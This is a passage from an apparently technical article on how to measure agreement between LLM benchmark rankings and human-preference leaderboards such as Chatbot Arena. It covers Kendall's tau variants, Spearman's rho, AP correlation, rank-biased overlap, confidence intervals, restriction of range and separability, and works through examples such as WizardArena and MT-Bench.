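- Llama-2-70B-Chat and Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-DPO
- Vicuna-33B and Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral-DPO
- DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat

The tied pair, OpenChat-3.5 and DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat, counts neither for nor against. This leaves 247 pairs in the same order.

There are two common ways to handle the tie. Dividing by all 253 pairs gives a version called τ-a, which here is (247 − 5)/253 ≈ 0.957. The other version, τ-b, shrinks the denominator to allow for ties:

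$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(n_0 - n_1)(n_0 - n_2)}} = \frac{247 - 5}{\sqrt{252 \times 253}} \approx 0.958$$

Here n<sub>0</sub> is the total number of pairs, n<sub>1</sub> is the number of pairs tied in the human ranking, and n<sub>2</sub> is the number tied in the benchmark.

Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that τ-a and τ-b both treat a tie as missing information, meaning that one of the models is really ahead but the data don't show which. τ-a is the average τ over every way of breaking the ties, and Kendall meant it for measuring a ranking's accuracy against a reference. τ-b is for comparing two rankings when neither is the reference. By that reasoning, τ-a is the better choice for checking a benchmark, although Python's SciPy library computes τ-b by default.

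The choice between τ-a and τ-b hardly matters with one tie in 253 pairs, but it matters a good deal when a benchmark gives many models the same score. Suppose people rank four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a benchmark gives A and B one score and C and D a lower one. The benchmark orders four pairs correctly and ties the other two, so τ-a is 4/6 ≈ 0.67 and τ-b is 4/√(4 × 6) ≈ 0.82. A paper that reports "Kendall's τ" for scores with many ties should therefore specify the version.

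### Why τ is usually lower than ρ

On the 23 models, ρ is 0.992 and τ is about 0.96, although both describe the same two rankings. The reason is that τ counts reversed pairs, while ρ also takes into account how far apart the models in each reversed pair are. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, prove this for continuous data. For a finite ranking without ties, the relation is

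$$\frac{1-\rho}{1-\tau} = \frac{3\,\bar g}{n+1}$$

where ḡ is the average number of places between the two models of a reversed pair in the human ranking. A pair of models picked at random is (n + 1)/3 places apart on average. So τ is lower than ρ whenever the reversed pairs are closer together than random pairs.

When a benchmark reverses the human order of two models, the models are usually similar in strength. In the running example, the models in the five reversed pairs are 1.5 places apart on average, compared with 8 for random pairs.

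τ can also be higher than ρ. If a benchmark put the best of the 23 models last but kept the other 22 in the correct order, it would reverse 22 pairs, with the models in each pair 11.5 places apart on average. Then τ would be 0.83 and ρ would be 0.75.

No formula converts one coefficient into the other. With many models and a τ of 0.80, ρ can be anything from 0.70 to 0.98, according to the bounds Schreyer and colleagues discuss. Comparing one benchmark's ρ with another's τ can therefore put the two benchmarks in the wrong order. Li and colleagues calculated both coefficients for three benchmarks, using the same 20 models and all English votes. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

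| Benchmark | ρ | τ | Reversed pairs | Average places apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 93.2% | 80.0% | 19 | 2.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 91.9% | 77.9% | 21 | 2.6 |
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 64.2% | 34 | 2.0 |

MT-Bench ranks last on both coefficients, but a reader who saw its ρ of 89.9% in one paper and Arena-Hard-Auto's τ of 80.0% in another might conclude that MT-Bench was better.

MT-Bench trails AlpacaEval by only two points on ρ but by almost 14 on τ. It reversed many more pairs of models, but the models in those pairs were ranked closer together, and ρ penalises such reversals less. A developer choosing between similar models needs those pairs ordered correctly, so τ is more useful here.

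### Correlating the scores instead of the ranks

Some papers report Pearson's correlation between the scores themselves. If x stands for the models' human ratings and y for their benchmark scores, it is

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(x,y)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)\,\text{Var}(y)}}$$

To get the covariance, multiply each model's distance from the mean rating by its distance from the mean score, and average the products over all models.

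Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line, while rank correlation measures only how consistently a higher score on one list goes with a higher score on the other.

For the 23 models, r is 0.93, well below the ρ of 0.992, because rating gaps on WizardArena aren't proportional to those on Chatbot Arena. From GPT-4o down to Starling-LM-7B-Beta, in tenth place, ratings fall by 158 points on Chatbot Arena and 123 on WizardArena. From there down to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, in last place, they fall by 99 points on Chatbot Arena and 378 on WizardArena. This difference in spacing has almost no effect on ρ because the order is nearly the same, but someone who used a straight line to predict a new model's Chatbot Arena rating from its WizardArena rating would make systematic errors.

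Pearson's r also has the opposite weakness, because a few models with extreme scores can dominate it. Suppose people rate five models 1250, 1245, 1240, 1235 and 1000, and a benchmark gives them 70, 71, 72, 73 and 20. The benchmark reverses the order of the top four models, and ρ is 0. Yet r is 0.995, because both lists put the fifth model far below the rest.

*Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can depend on this choice. The team combined several existing tests with checkable answers, covering factual recall, social bias and problem solving, into a single score for each model. They then correlated both that score and MMLU scores with Chatbot Arena's ratings.

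| Compared with Chatbot Arena | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Project MPG | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Project MPG looks like a better stand-in for human votes than MMLU when judged by the correlation of scores, which is the result in the paper's abstract, but MMLU looks better when judged by the correlation of ranks. Someone estimating a new model's rating has some reason to prefer the correlation of scores, but someone predicting which of two models people will prefer should use the correlation of ranks.

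The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table because the figures may not all cover the same models. The paper gives a p-value for each correlation, which is the probability of seeing one at least that strong if the two lists were unrelated. The p-value for Project MPG's rank correlation (0.0095) is consistent with 13 models. With 13 models, its score correlation of 0.92 would have a p-value of about 0.00001, but the paper gives 0.0004, which suggests nine or ten models. The p-values for both MMLU correlations are consistent with 12 models. With so few models, adding or removing one or two could account for part of the gap between Project MPG and MMLU.

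### What a rank correlation misses

Neither ρ nor τ reflects the size of the differences between models. Suppose three models have ratings of 1250, 1240 and 1100 based on human preferences. One benchmark gives exactly the same ratings, and another gives 1250, 1110 and 1100. Both benchmarks have a ρ and τ of 1. But the human ratings imply that people prefer the middle model to the weakest in 69% of comparisons, while the second benchmark's ratings imply 51%. A developer who relied on the second benchmark might decide that the middle model was not worth its higher price. Pearson's r would be below 1 for this benchmark, but it would still be 1 for a benchmark that multiplied every gap by ten.

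A second problem, already seen with Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku, is that a swap between two models that the votes can't tell apart counts as a full error. Suppose people rate four models 1250, 1248, 1150 and 1050, each give or take five points. One benchmark swaps the top two models, and another swaps the middle two. Both have a τ of 0.67 and a ρ of 0.80. The first benchmark may not have made a mistake, but the second has put a model above one that people rate 98 points higher. In the running example, the human intervals overlap for four of the five reversed pairs.

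Research on search engines, known as information retrieval, ran into the same problem earlier. Researchers in that field often check a cheap way of ranking search systems against an expensive one based on many human judgments. *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) examined 11 collections of results from TREC, an annual competition for search systems. In each collection, between 22% and 37% of the pairs of systems did not differ significantly. The paper also points out that a cheap method can put three systems in the right order, which gives a τ of 1, without finding a significant difference between any of them.

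Their remedy, τ<sub>Sig</sub>, gives each pair a score of 1 minus a penalty and averages the scores:

| Order of the pair | Where the difference is significant | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Both rankings or neither | 0 |
| Same | One ranking only | α |
| Opposite | Neither ranking | β |
| Opposite | One ranking only | α + β |
| Opposite | Both rankings | 2 |

The user chooses α and β. Setting α to 0 and β to 2 gives ordinary τ. Setting α to 1 lowers the cheap method's score in the three-system case from 1 to 0 if the expensive method found all three differences significant. Confidence agreement uses a similar idea.

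A high correlation can also hide one badly misplaced model. If a benchmark put the fifth-best of 23 models in 15th place and kept the others in the correct order, ρ would be 0.946 and τ 0.921. Both values are high, but the benchmark would be useless to that model's developer.

MT-Bench ranks some models far from where human voters put them. Luo and colleagues list MT-Bench scores for 22 of the 23 models. Among these, DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat came sixth on MT-Bench but tied for 15th with voters. GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 was nine places too high and Llama-2-70B-Chat eight places too low. The ρ for these 22 models is 0.77, slightly below the 79.36% that the paper reports for MT-Bench. That is low enough to suggest a problem, but it doesn't show which models are affected. One more line of code can list the models with the largest rank differences.

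Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ count a swap at the bottom of the ranking as much as a swap at the top, though most readers of a leaderboard care more about the best models. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, give an example with eight systems whose true order is 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. One method scrambles the top half (4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8), and another scrambles the bottom half (1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6). Each reverses five of the 28 pairs, so both have a τ of 0.643. Both also have a ρ of 0.786.

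The same paper shows that τ can be high overall even when the best systems are ranked badly. At one TREC competition, a method that judged only the first document returned by each system had a τ of 0.733 with the full ranking. Among the ten worst systems τ was 0.955, but among the ten best it was −0.378, so the method put the best systems closer to reverse order than to the right one. Judging six documents per system raised the overall τ to 0.898, just below the 0.9 at which researchers in the field often treat two rankings as practically equivalent, but τ among the ten best systems was still only 0.156.

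### AP correlation

Yilmaz and colleagues proposed a version of τ that gives more weight to the top. They based it on average precision, a common measure of search quality, and named it AP correlation. It works down the benchmark's ranking from second place and asks, for each model, what share of the models above it really belong above it:

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

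Here C(i) is the number of models above place i that are also above the model at place i in the human ranking. Every place has equal weight in the sum, but places near the top have few models above them, so each mistake there lowers the sum more.

In the ranking 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8, system 3 is in second place with only system 4 above it. System 4 should be below it, so the share for second place is 0. The shares for third and fourth place are 0 and 1/3, and the last four places each have a share of 1. The sum is 4.33, and τ<sub>AP</sub> is 2 × 4.33/7 − 1 ≈ 0.24. The ranking that scrambles the bottom half instead of the top half scores 0.77.

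If errors fall evenly through the ranking, AP correlation is expected to equal τ, so comparing the two is useful. When AP correlation is clearly lower, the benchmark probably ranks the best models less accurately than the rest. In the running example it is 0.956, almost the same as τ-a, so the five reversals aren't concentrated at either end. Swapping Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku, in sixth and seventh place, lowers AP correlation nearly three times as much as swapping DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, in 17th and 18th.

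AP correlation assumes that one of the rankings is correct. That suits a check against human votes, but the result depends on which ranking is used as the reference. It is 0.43 when 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8 is the reference and 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 is under test, but 0.24 when the roles are reversed. When neither ranking is the reference, Yilmaz and colleagues suggest averaging the two values. The formula also assumes no ties, although later researchers have extended it to handle them.

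### Rank-biased overlap

All the coefficients so far require both rankings to contain the same models, but published leaderboards often list only the leading models or cover different sets. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduces rank-biased overlap (RBO), a measure designed for incomplete lists that share only some items, such as the results of two search engines.

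RBO compares the top models of the two lists at every depth. If the two top threes have two models in common, for instance, the agreement at depth 3 is 2/3. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements:

$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

A<sub>d</sub> is the agreement at depth d, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights fall. RBO is the expected agreement at the depth where a reader stops, if the reader starts at the top of both lists and, after each place, goes on to the next with probability p. With p = 0.8, the reader stops at the fifth place on average.

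Suppose a human leaderboard ranks the top five models as A B C D E, and a benchmark ranks them as A C B F D. Model E appears only on the first list and F only on the second, so neither ρ nor τ can use the complete lists. Rank-biased overlap can, because it uses the agreement at each depth, meaning the share of models the two lists have in common down to that place. The agreements at depths 1 to 5 are 1, 1/2, 1, 3/4 and 4/5. With p = 0.8, these contribute 0.55 to the score, and the unknown places below fifth carry the remaining 33% of the weight. The usual estimate assumes that agreement stays at its last known value, 4/5, which adds 0.26 for a total of 0.81. Webber and colleagues also provide lower and upper limits, which show how much the score depends on the missing places.

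The table compares the coefficients on the eight-system example and on the 23 models. For the 23 models, the values in the last three rows are averages over the two ways of breaking the tie.

| Coefficient | Top half scrambled | Bottom half scrambled | WizardArena, 23 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.992 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.957 |
| AP correlation | 0.238 | 0.766 | 0.956 |
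| RBO (p = 0.8) | 0.597 | 0.954 | 0.985 |

Unlike AP correlation, RBO treats the two lists alike, but its score depends on p. The ranking that scrambles the top half scores 0.21 with p = 0.5, 0.60 with p = 0.8 and 0.78 with p = 0.9. Anyone using RBO should choose p before seeing the results, based on how many of the top models matter for the decision.

RBO also ranges from 0 to 1 rather than −1 to 1, and a score of 0 means that the lists have no models in common. Two rankings of the same eight models in exactly opposite orders still score 0.33 with p = 0.8, because the lists share more models as the depth increases. A reader used to correlations could mistake 0.33 for weak agreement.

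Webber and colleagues assume that tied items occupy the same rank. Corsi and Urbano developed versions of the measure that treat a tie as uncertainty about the order, as Kendall did. Their treatment suits the tie in the running example better, because the published ratings are rounded to whole numbers and one of the two models presumably had a slightly higher rating before rounding.

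## How the choice of models changes the correlation

The same benchmark can have very different correlations with Chatbot Arena in different papers. The table below gives published values of ρ for three benchmarks, some of them from Li and colleagues and from Luo and colleagues. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compare existing benchmarks with their own new ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt existing benchmarks in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* to find which parts of the design matter most.

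| Benchmark | Source of the figure | Number of models | ρ with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.932 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Luo and colleagues | Not stated | 0.904 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Gao and colleagues | 18 | 0.889 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Zhao and colleagues | 9 | 0.857 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Raju and colleagues | 10 | 0.187 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.919 |
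| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Zhao and colleagues | 9 | 0.821 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Raju and colleagues | 10 | 0.297 |
| MT-Bench | Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.899 |
| MT-Bench | Zhao and colleagues | 9 | 0.829 |
| MT-Bench | Luo and colleagues | Not stated | 0.794 |

### What else differs between the papers

Besides the number of models, the papers differ in the date of the Chatbot Arena rankings they used, and not all of them used the benchmark in its original form. Gao and colleagues reran the judging, and the 0.889 in the table comes from the version closest to the original, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-4-0314 as anchor and a five-step scale. With the same prompts and 18 models, ρ fell to 0.79 when they replaced the Bradley–Terry fit with a simple win rate, and rose to 0.93 when they kept the fit but asked the judge only which answer was better.

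The label "9 LLMs" in Zhao and colleagues' paper is probably wrong for the three benchmarks in the table. With nine models and no ties, ρ moves in steps of 1/60, so it can be 0.850 or 0.867 but not the 0.857 reported for Arena-Hard-Auto. That figure fits seven or eight models, while AlpacaEval's fits seven and MT-Bench's fits six. Some of the nine models probably had no published scores on these benchmarks. Auto-Arena's correlation, 0.917, does fit nine models. The paper presents this as a six-point lead over Arena-Hard-Auto, but if the label is wrong, the two correlations come from different sets of models. With eight models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes ρ by 0.024, so six points amount to two or three such swaps.

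The two lowest figures, both from Raju and colleagues, look like calculation errors. Their ten models form 45 pairs, and the paper reports that Arena-Hard-Auto agreed with Chatbot Arena on 75.5% of them, or 34 pairs, so at most 11 pairs can be in the opposite order. In a ranking of ten, the models in reversed pairs can't be more than five places apart on average, so ρ must be at least 0.33, but the paper gives 0.187. It also lists the same ρ, 0.0787, for three different judges on the team's own benchmark, although their agreement with Chatbot Arena ranged from 67% to 77%. The ρ of 0.297 for AlpacaEval is compatible with its agreement figure, but it comes from the same table and deserves little trust.

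Without those two figures, the values in the table range from 0.79 to 0.93. Much of that spread could be due to chance in which models were chosen.

### An interval for ρ

With only a dozen models, one model can change the correlation substantially. Luo and colleagues report Arena-Hard-Auto scores for 12 of the models in the running example, and these give a ρ of 0.87. Leaving out GPT-3.5-Turbo, which voters placed 11th of the 12 and the benchmark seventh, raises ρ to 0.94. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, since Luo and colleagues are inconsistent about which version they rated.

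A confidence interval shows how much variation of this kind to expect. The usual method starts with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that errors are roughly symmetrical:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For Spearman's ρ, the statisticians Bonett and Wright proposed this approximate standard error for z, where n is the number of models:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^2/2}{n-3}}$$

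For Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.932 on 20 models, z is 1.673 and its standard error is 0.290. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range for z from 1.104 to 2.243. The last step is to convert both ends back into correlations:

$$\rho = \frac{e^{2z}-1}{e^{2z}+1}$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.77 to 0.97 for AlpacaEval and 0.72 to 0.97 for MT-Bench.

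Other papers report correlations of 0.904, 0.889 and 0.857 for Arena-Hard-Auto, all within its interval. These values are compatible with a single underlying correlation, but the differences in judging could also explain why they vary.

The 95% confidence interval for the correlation narrows slowly as the number of models grows. For a ρ of 0.90, it runs from 0.53 to 0.98 with 10 models, from 0.72 to 0.97 with 20, and from 0.81 to 0.95 with 50.

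These intervals assume that the models are a random sample from a larger population, such as all the models someone might want to test, but real selections are rarely random. Several models often come from the same company and share training data, so 20 models may provide less information than 20 independent ones. The approximation is also poor with fewer than about ten models or when ρ is very close to 1, so it isn't suitable for WizardArena's 0.992.

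Papers still compare rankings on very few models. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on dialogue games and compared the English results for five models with their ranks on LMArena. Kendall's τ was 0.60, so eight of the ten pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. Five models in random order would match at least that well about 12% of the time. The paper rightly describes its coefficients as "descriptive rather than significant".

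Most of the disagreement came from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which was third of the five in the games but 91st on LMArena. If voters prefer both of the models that finished below it in the games, as its LMArena rank suggests, those two pairs are the only reversals, and the other four models are in the same order in both rankings. The paper also reports a τ of 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. With five models, one more reversed pair is enough to lower τ from 0.60 to 0.40.

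### Comparing two benchmarks on the same models

The intervals for Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench overlap almost completely, but that doesn't show whether one benchmark matches human votes better. Both correlations come from the same 20 models and human ratings, which the separate intervals don't take into account. If one model's human rating is unusually high by luck, both correlations may fall while the difference between them barely changes.

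A paired bootstrap takes it into account:

1. Draw 20 models at random from the 20, putting each back after drawing it. Keep each model's human rating together with its scores on both benchmarks.
2. Calculate ρ for each benchmark on this sample, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 95% interval of the differences.

If the bootstrap interval for the difference between two benchmarks' correlations includes zero, the data don't establish which benchmark has the higher correlation. When resampling draws the same model twice, the copies tie in every ranking, which slightly distorts the results. Recomputing the correlations with a few models left out at a time is a useful check.

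Without the individual scores, it is still possible to work out how closely the two errors would have to be related for the difference between Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench to be clear. On Fisher's scale, the two correlations are 1.673 and 1.467, so they differ by 0.206. If c is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.0835 \times (1-c)}$$

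where 0.0835 is the average of the two squared standard errors. With independent errors, this is 0.41, twice the difference itself. The difference reaches the usual 5% level of significance only if c is above about 0.93. Errors on the same models are certainly related, but two benchmarks with different prompts and scoring methods would have to make remarkably similar mistakes to reach that level.

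### Resampling prompts or models

A bootstrap interval for the correlation may not account for the choice of models. Gao and colleagues, for example, resampled prompts and comparisons 1,000 times but used the same 18 models throughout. Their intervals show how much the correlation would vary if someone tested those models on other prompts of the same kind.

Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of judgments, comparing more pairs of models on fewer prompts lowered both the average correlation and the lower end of its interval. They recommend using more prompts instead.

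A developer with a new model faces a different uncertainty, because that model was not among the 18. Resampling the models can estimate this uncertainty. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) collected published results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks and repeatedly calculated τ on random subsets of the models. With the smallest subsets, the standard deviation of τ approached 0.25. The τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the subset.

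The spread of correlations shrank as the subsets grew. Part of this decrease would happen anyway, because large subsets of one limited pool contain mostly the same models. A bootstrap with replacement avoids this problem. It can also account for uncertainty from both the choice of models and the votes and prompts, if each round resamples all three.

### Restriction of range

Even a large sample of models can give a misleading correlation if its range of quality differs from that of the models a developer wants to compare. A narrow range lowers the correlation, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

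Suppose a benchmark's scores follow the human ratings along a straight line, with random errors of the same size at every level. Choosing models with similar human ratings shrinks the real differences between them but not the errors. If r is the Pearson correlation in the full set and the chosen models have a standard deviation u times as large, the expected correlation among them is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

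If r = 0.93 for the original set of models, halving their spread lowers the correlation to 0.78, and quartering the spread lowers it to 0.53, even though the benchmark is as accurate as before. By the same formula, widening the spread raises the correlation, so adding a few very weak models to a test is an easy way to increase it.

MT-Bench scores for 22 of the models in the running example illustrate this with real data (Gemini 1.5 Pro has no MT-Bench score).

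| Models, by Chatbot Arena rating | Range of ratings | ρ with MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 1009–1266 | 0.77 |
| Upper 11 | 1097–1266 | 0.90 |
| Lower 11 | 1009–1091 | 0.60 |
| Top 4 | 1227–1266 | 0.40 |

The correlation is lower in the lower half, as expected from the formula, because that half covers 82 rating points and the upper half covers 169. But the upper half also has a higher correlation than the full set, even though the full set has the widest range. The assumption of equal errors fails here because MT-Bench's worst errors are in the lower half. It scored DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo far above their human ranks, ahead of several models from the upper half. Without those two, ρ for the remaining 20 models is 0.87.

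The ρ of 0.40 for the top four models is very weak evidence that the two rankings agree, because nine of the 24 possible orders of four models give a ρ of at least 0.40.

MT-Bench's correlation with human preferences is 0.90 for the models in the upper half of this table and 0.60 for those in the lower half. Because the correlation depends on which models are included, it needs to be reported with a list of the models, or at least the range of their human ratings.

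### Agreement on close pairs

To measure how well a benchmark orders similar models, Gao and colleagues introduced a version of Kendall's τ that they call controllable τ. It counts a pair of models only if it meets two conditions:

- Their human ratings differ by no more than a chosen threshold, u.
- The 95% intervals of their human ratings do not overlap.

The second condition excludes pairs that the human votes can't separate either. Controllable τ is τ-b calculated on the remaining pairs, and lowering u restricts it to closer pairs.

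Gao and colleagues tried this with 12 judges and the prompts of both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto. In almost every combination, agreement fell sharply as u decreased. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as judge, it was 25 points lower for pairs of models whose Chatbot Arena ratings differed by about 40 or less. At a 40-point gap, voters prefer the higher-rated model in about 56% of comparisons. If agreement fell from the τ of 0.75 that this judge reached when comparing answers in pairs, the share of model pairs ordered correctly dropped from about seven in eight to about three in four.

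The correlations at the smallest thresholds are based on very little data. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and the smallest threshold used 5% of them, or at most eight. Reversing one of eight pairs changes τ by 0.25, so the general decline is more convincing than the exact value at any one threshold.

The running example allows the same check. The next table uses the 22 models that have scores on both WizardArena and MT-Bench.

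| Pairs with separate human intervals | Number of pairs | τ, WizardArena | τ, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings more than 40 points apart | 157 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Ratings at most 40 points apart | 47 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| All | 204 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

MT-Bench puts 19 of the 47 close pairs in the wrong order, which is only slightly better than chance. WizardArena gets one wrong, so the decline on close pairs isn't inevitable. These results come from a single set of models, though, and Luo and colleagues may have refined WizardArena's design while looking at some of the same ratings.

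The overall τ depends on the mix of close and distant pairs. Here, more than three quarters of the pairs are over 40 points apart, which raises MT-Bench's overall τ to 0.66. With a different selection of models, it could fall almost anywhere between 0.19 and 0.80, even if the benchmark's accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same.

### BenchBench's findings and recommendations

Perlitz and colleagues found the same pattern across many benchmarks. Average agreement between benchmarks was lower for sets of models adjacent in the ranking, such as those in third to seventh place, than for random sets, and the gap was larger for smaller sets. The researchers also report that the top three models are almost never in the same order on different benchmarks.

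The correlation also depended on the reference benchmark. On 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval 2.0 had a τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure general chat ability. Chatbot Arena's τ ranged from 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several tests with fixed answers, to 0.87 with MT-Bench.

That 0.87 is higher than the 0.64 that Li and colleagues found for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, also on 20 models. Perlitz and colleagues found that MT-Bench matches human votes better than AlpacaEval does (0.87 against 0.82), while Li and colleagues found the reverse (0.64 against 0.78). Perlitz and colleagues used results available by January 2024 and drew their models at random. Their AlpacaEval scores also appear to lack the correction for length, which they list as a separate benchmark. Any of these differences could have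 changed the order of the two benchmarks.

Perlitz and colleagues built their recommendations into a Python package called BenchBench:

- Use at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of quality.
- Combine several suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging each model's win rate across them.
- Compare a benchmark's correlation with those of other benchmarks, instead of using a fixed cut-off such as 0.8.
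- Report the agreement on small sets of neighbouring models as well as on large sets.

The first three recommendations together reduced the standard deviation of the agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.10. Each one alone reduced it to between 0.20 and 0.23. A later version of the work is titled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*.

A smaller standard deviation means that different researchers will get more similar correlations, but those correlations may still not measure what a reader needs to know. Selecting models at random from the full range makes the correlation more repeatable and usually higher, but it won't help a developer choose between two similar models. The fourth recommendation matters for this reason, even though it doesn't reduce the variation.

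Combining references has a similar drawback when the claim is about human preferences. If Chatbot Arena is one of ten benchmarks in the combined reference, a new benchmark can correlate well with that reference by matching the other nine. The human ranking should therefore remain the main reference, and the combined one can serve as a second comparison.

The third recommendation replaces the fixed cut-off with a relative one. BenchBench collects the correlations of other benchmarks with the same reference and calculates their average and standard deviation. A new benchmark passes if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average. This adjusts for a difficult set of models, on which every benchmark has a low correlation. It is also lenient, because about 84% of benchmarks would pass if the correlations followed a normal distribution. A new benchmark that matched human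 votes badly could also pass if most existing benchmarks did no better.

Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark may agree poorly with the reference on similar models either because it measures something different or because its scores are too noisy to rank those models consistently. BenchBench uses the published scores as they are, so its results don't show which cause applies.

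## Measuring whether a benchmark can tell models apart

A benchmark that orders two similar models differently from human voters may have scores too noisy to rank them. Separability measures how often a benchmark can tell two models apart despite this noise. It is the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals on the benchmark do not overlap.

### Calculating separability

The calculation needs only the scores and their 95% intervals. For each pair of models:

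1. Find the lower end of the interval for the model with the higher score.
2. Find the upper end of the interval for the other model.
3. Count the pair as separated if the first number is larger than the second.

On WizardArena, the intervals overlap for five of the running example's 253 pairs:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4-1106-Preview
- Command R+ and Claude 3 Haiku
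- OpenChat-3.5 and Llama-2-13B-Chat
- Vicuna-13B and Qwen-14B-Chat

That leaves 248 separated pairs, or 98.0%, the figure Luo and colleagues report. Chatbot Arena's intervals overlap for 28 pairs, leaving 225 separated (88.9%). This count treats WizardLM-70B-v1.0 and Vicuna-33B as separated, although their intervals touch at 1092. Treating them as overlapping gives 88.5%.

All five of WizardArena's overlapping pairs also overlap on Chatbot Arena, so WizardArena separates 23 pairs that the human votes don't. Its order matches the voters' ratings for 19 of these pairs and reverses them for three. The remaining pair, OpenChat-3.5 and DeepSeek-LLM-67B-Chat, is tied in the voters' ratings. The votes don't establish the right order for any of the 23 pairs, so they can't show whether WizardArena's extra separations are correct.

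WizardArena's intervals are only slightly narrower than Chatbot Arena's, with a median width of 10 points compared with 11. WizardArena's separability is higher mainly because it spreads the same models over almost twice as many points.

On the 20 models that Li and colleagues used, separability was 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto, 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2.0, 22.6% for MT-Bench (43 of 190 pairs) and 85.8% for Chatbot Arena. Like a correlation, separability depends on the choice of models. Adding one model far weaker than the other 20 would add 20 separated pairs and raise MT-Bench's separability to 30%, without making it better at distinguishing the original models.

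### How strict the overlap rule is

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. Suppose two scores have standard errors s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its score, so the intervals separate only when the difference exceeds 1.96(s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>). But if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is smaller than s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>, because the errors partly cancel out. In units of that standard error, the rule requires a difference of

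$$z = \frac{1.96\,(s_1+s_2)}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}$$

When the two models have equal standard errors, the overlap rule requires a difference of 1.96 × √2 ≈ 2.77 standard errors of the difference, while an ordinary test at the 5% level requires only 1.96. If the models were equal, a difference of at least 2.77 would occur about 0.6% of the time, roughly a ninth of the 5% error rate the rule appears to have.

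MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checked this by simulation for ecologists, who often compare species counts by seeing whether their intervals overlap. In a typical run of 10,000 comparisons between samples from the same population, the 95% intervals failed to overlap 0.5% of the time, while the 84% intervals failed to overlap 4.6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Using 84% intervals therefore makes the overlap rule behave approximately like a 5% test, provided the two errors are similar in size and independent.

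GPT-4-1106-Preview and Llama-3-70B-Instruct have Chatbot Arena ratings of 1232 and 1227, and their intervals, 1228–1235 and 1224–1230, overlap by two points. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 1.8 and 1.5. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.35 and z is 5/2.35 ≈ 2.1, so the difference is significant at the 5% level despite the overlap.

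By the same calculation, 13 of the 28 pairs with overlapping intervals on Chatbot Arena differ significantly. An ordinary 5% test would raise separability from 88.9% to 94.1%. Overlap is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists as a common error the belief that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference.

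### The anchor's zero-width interval

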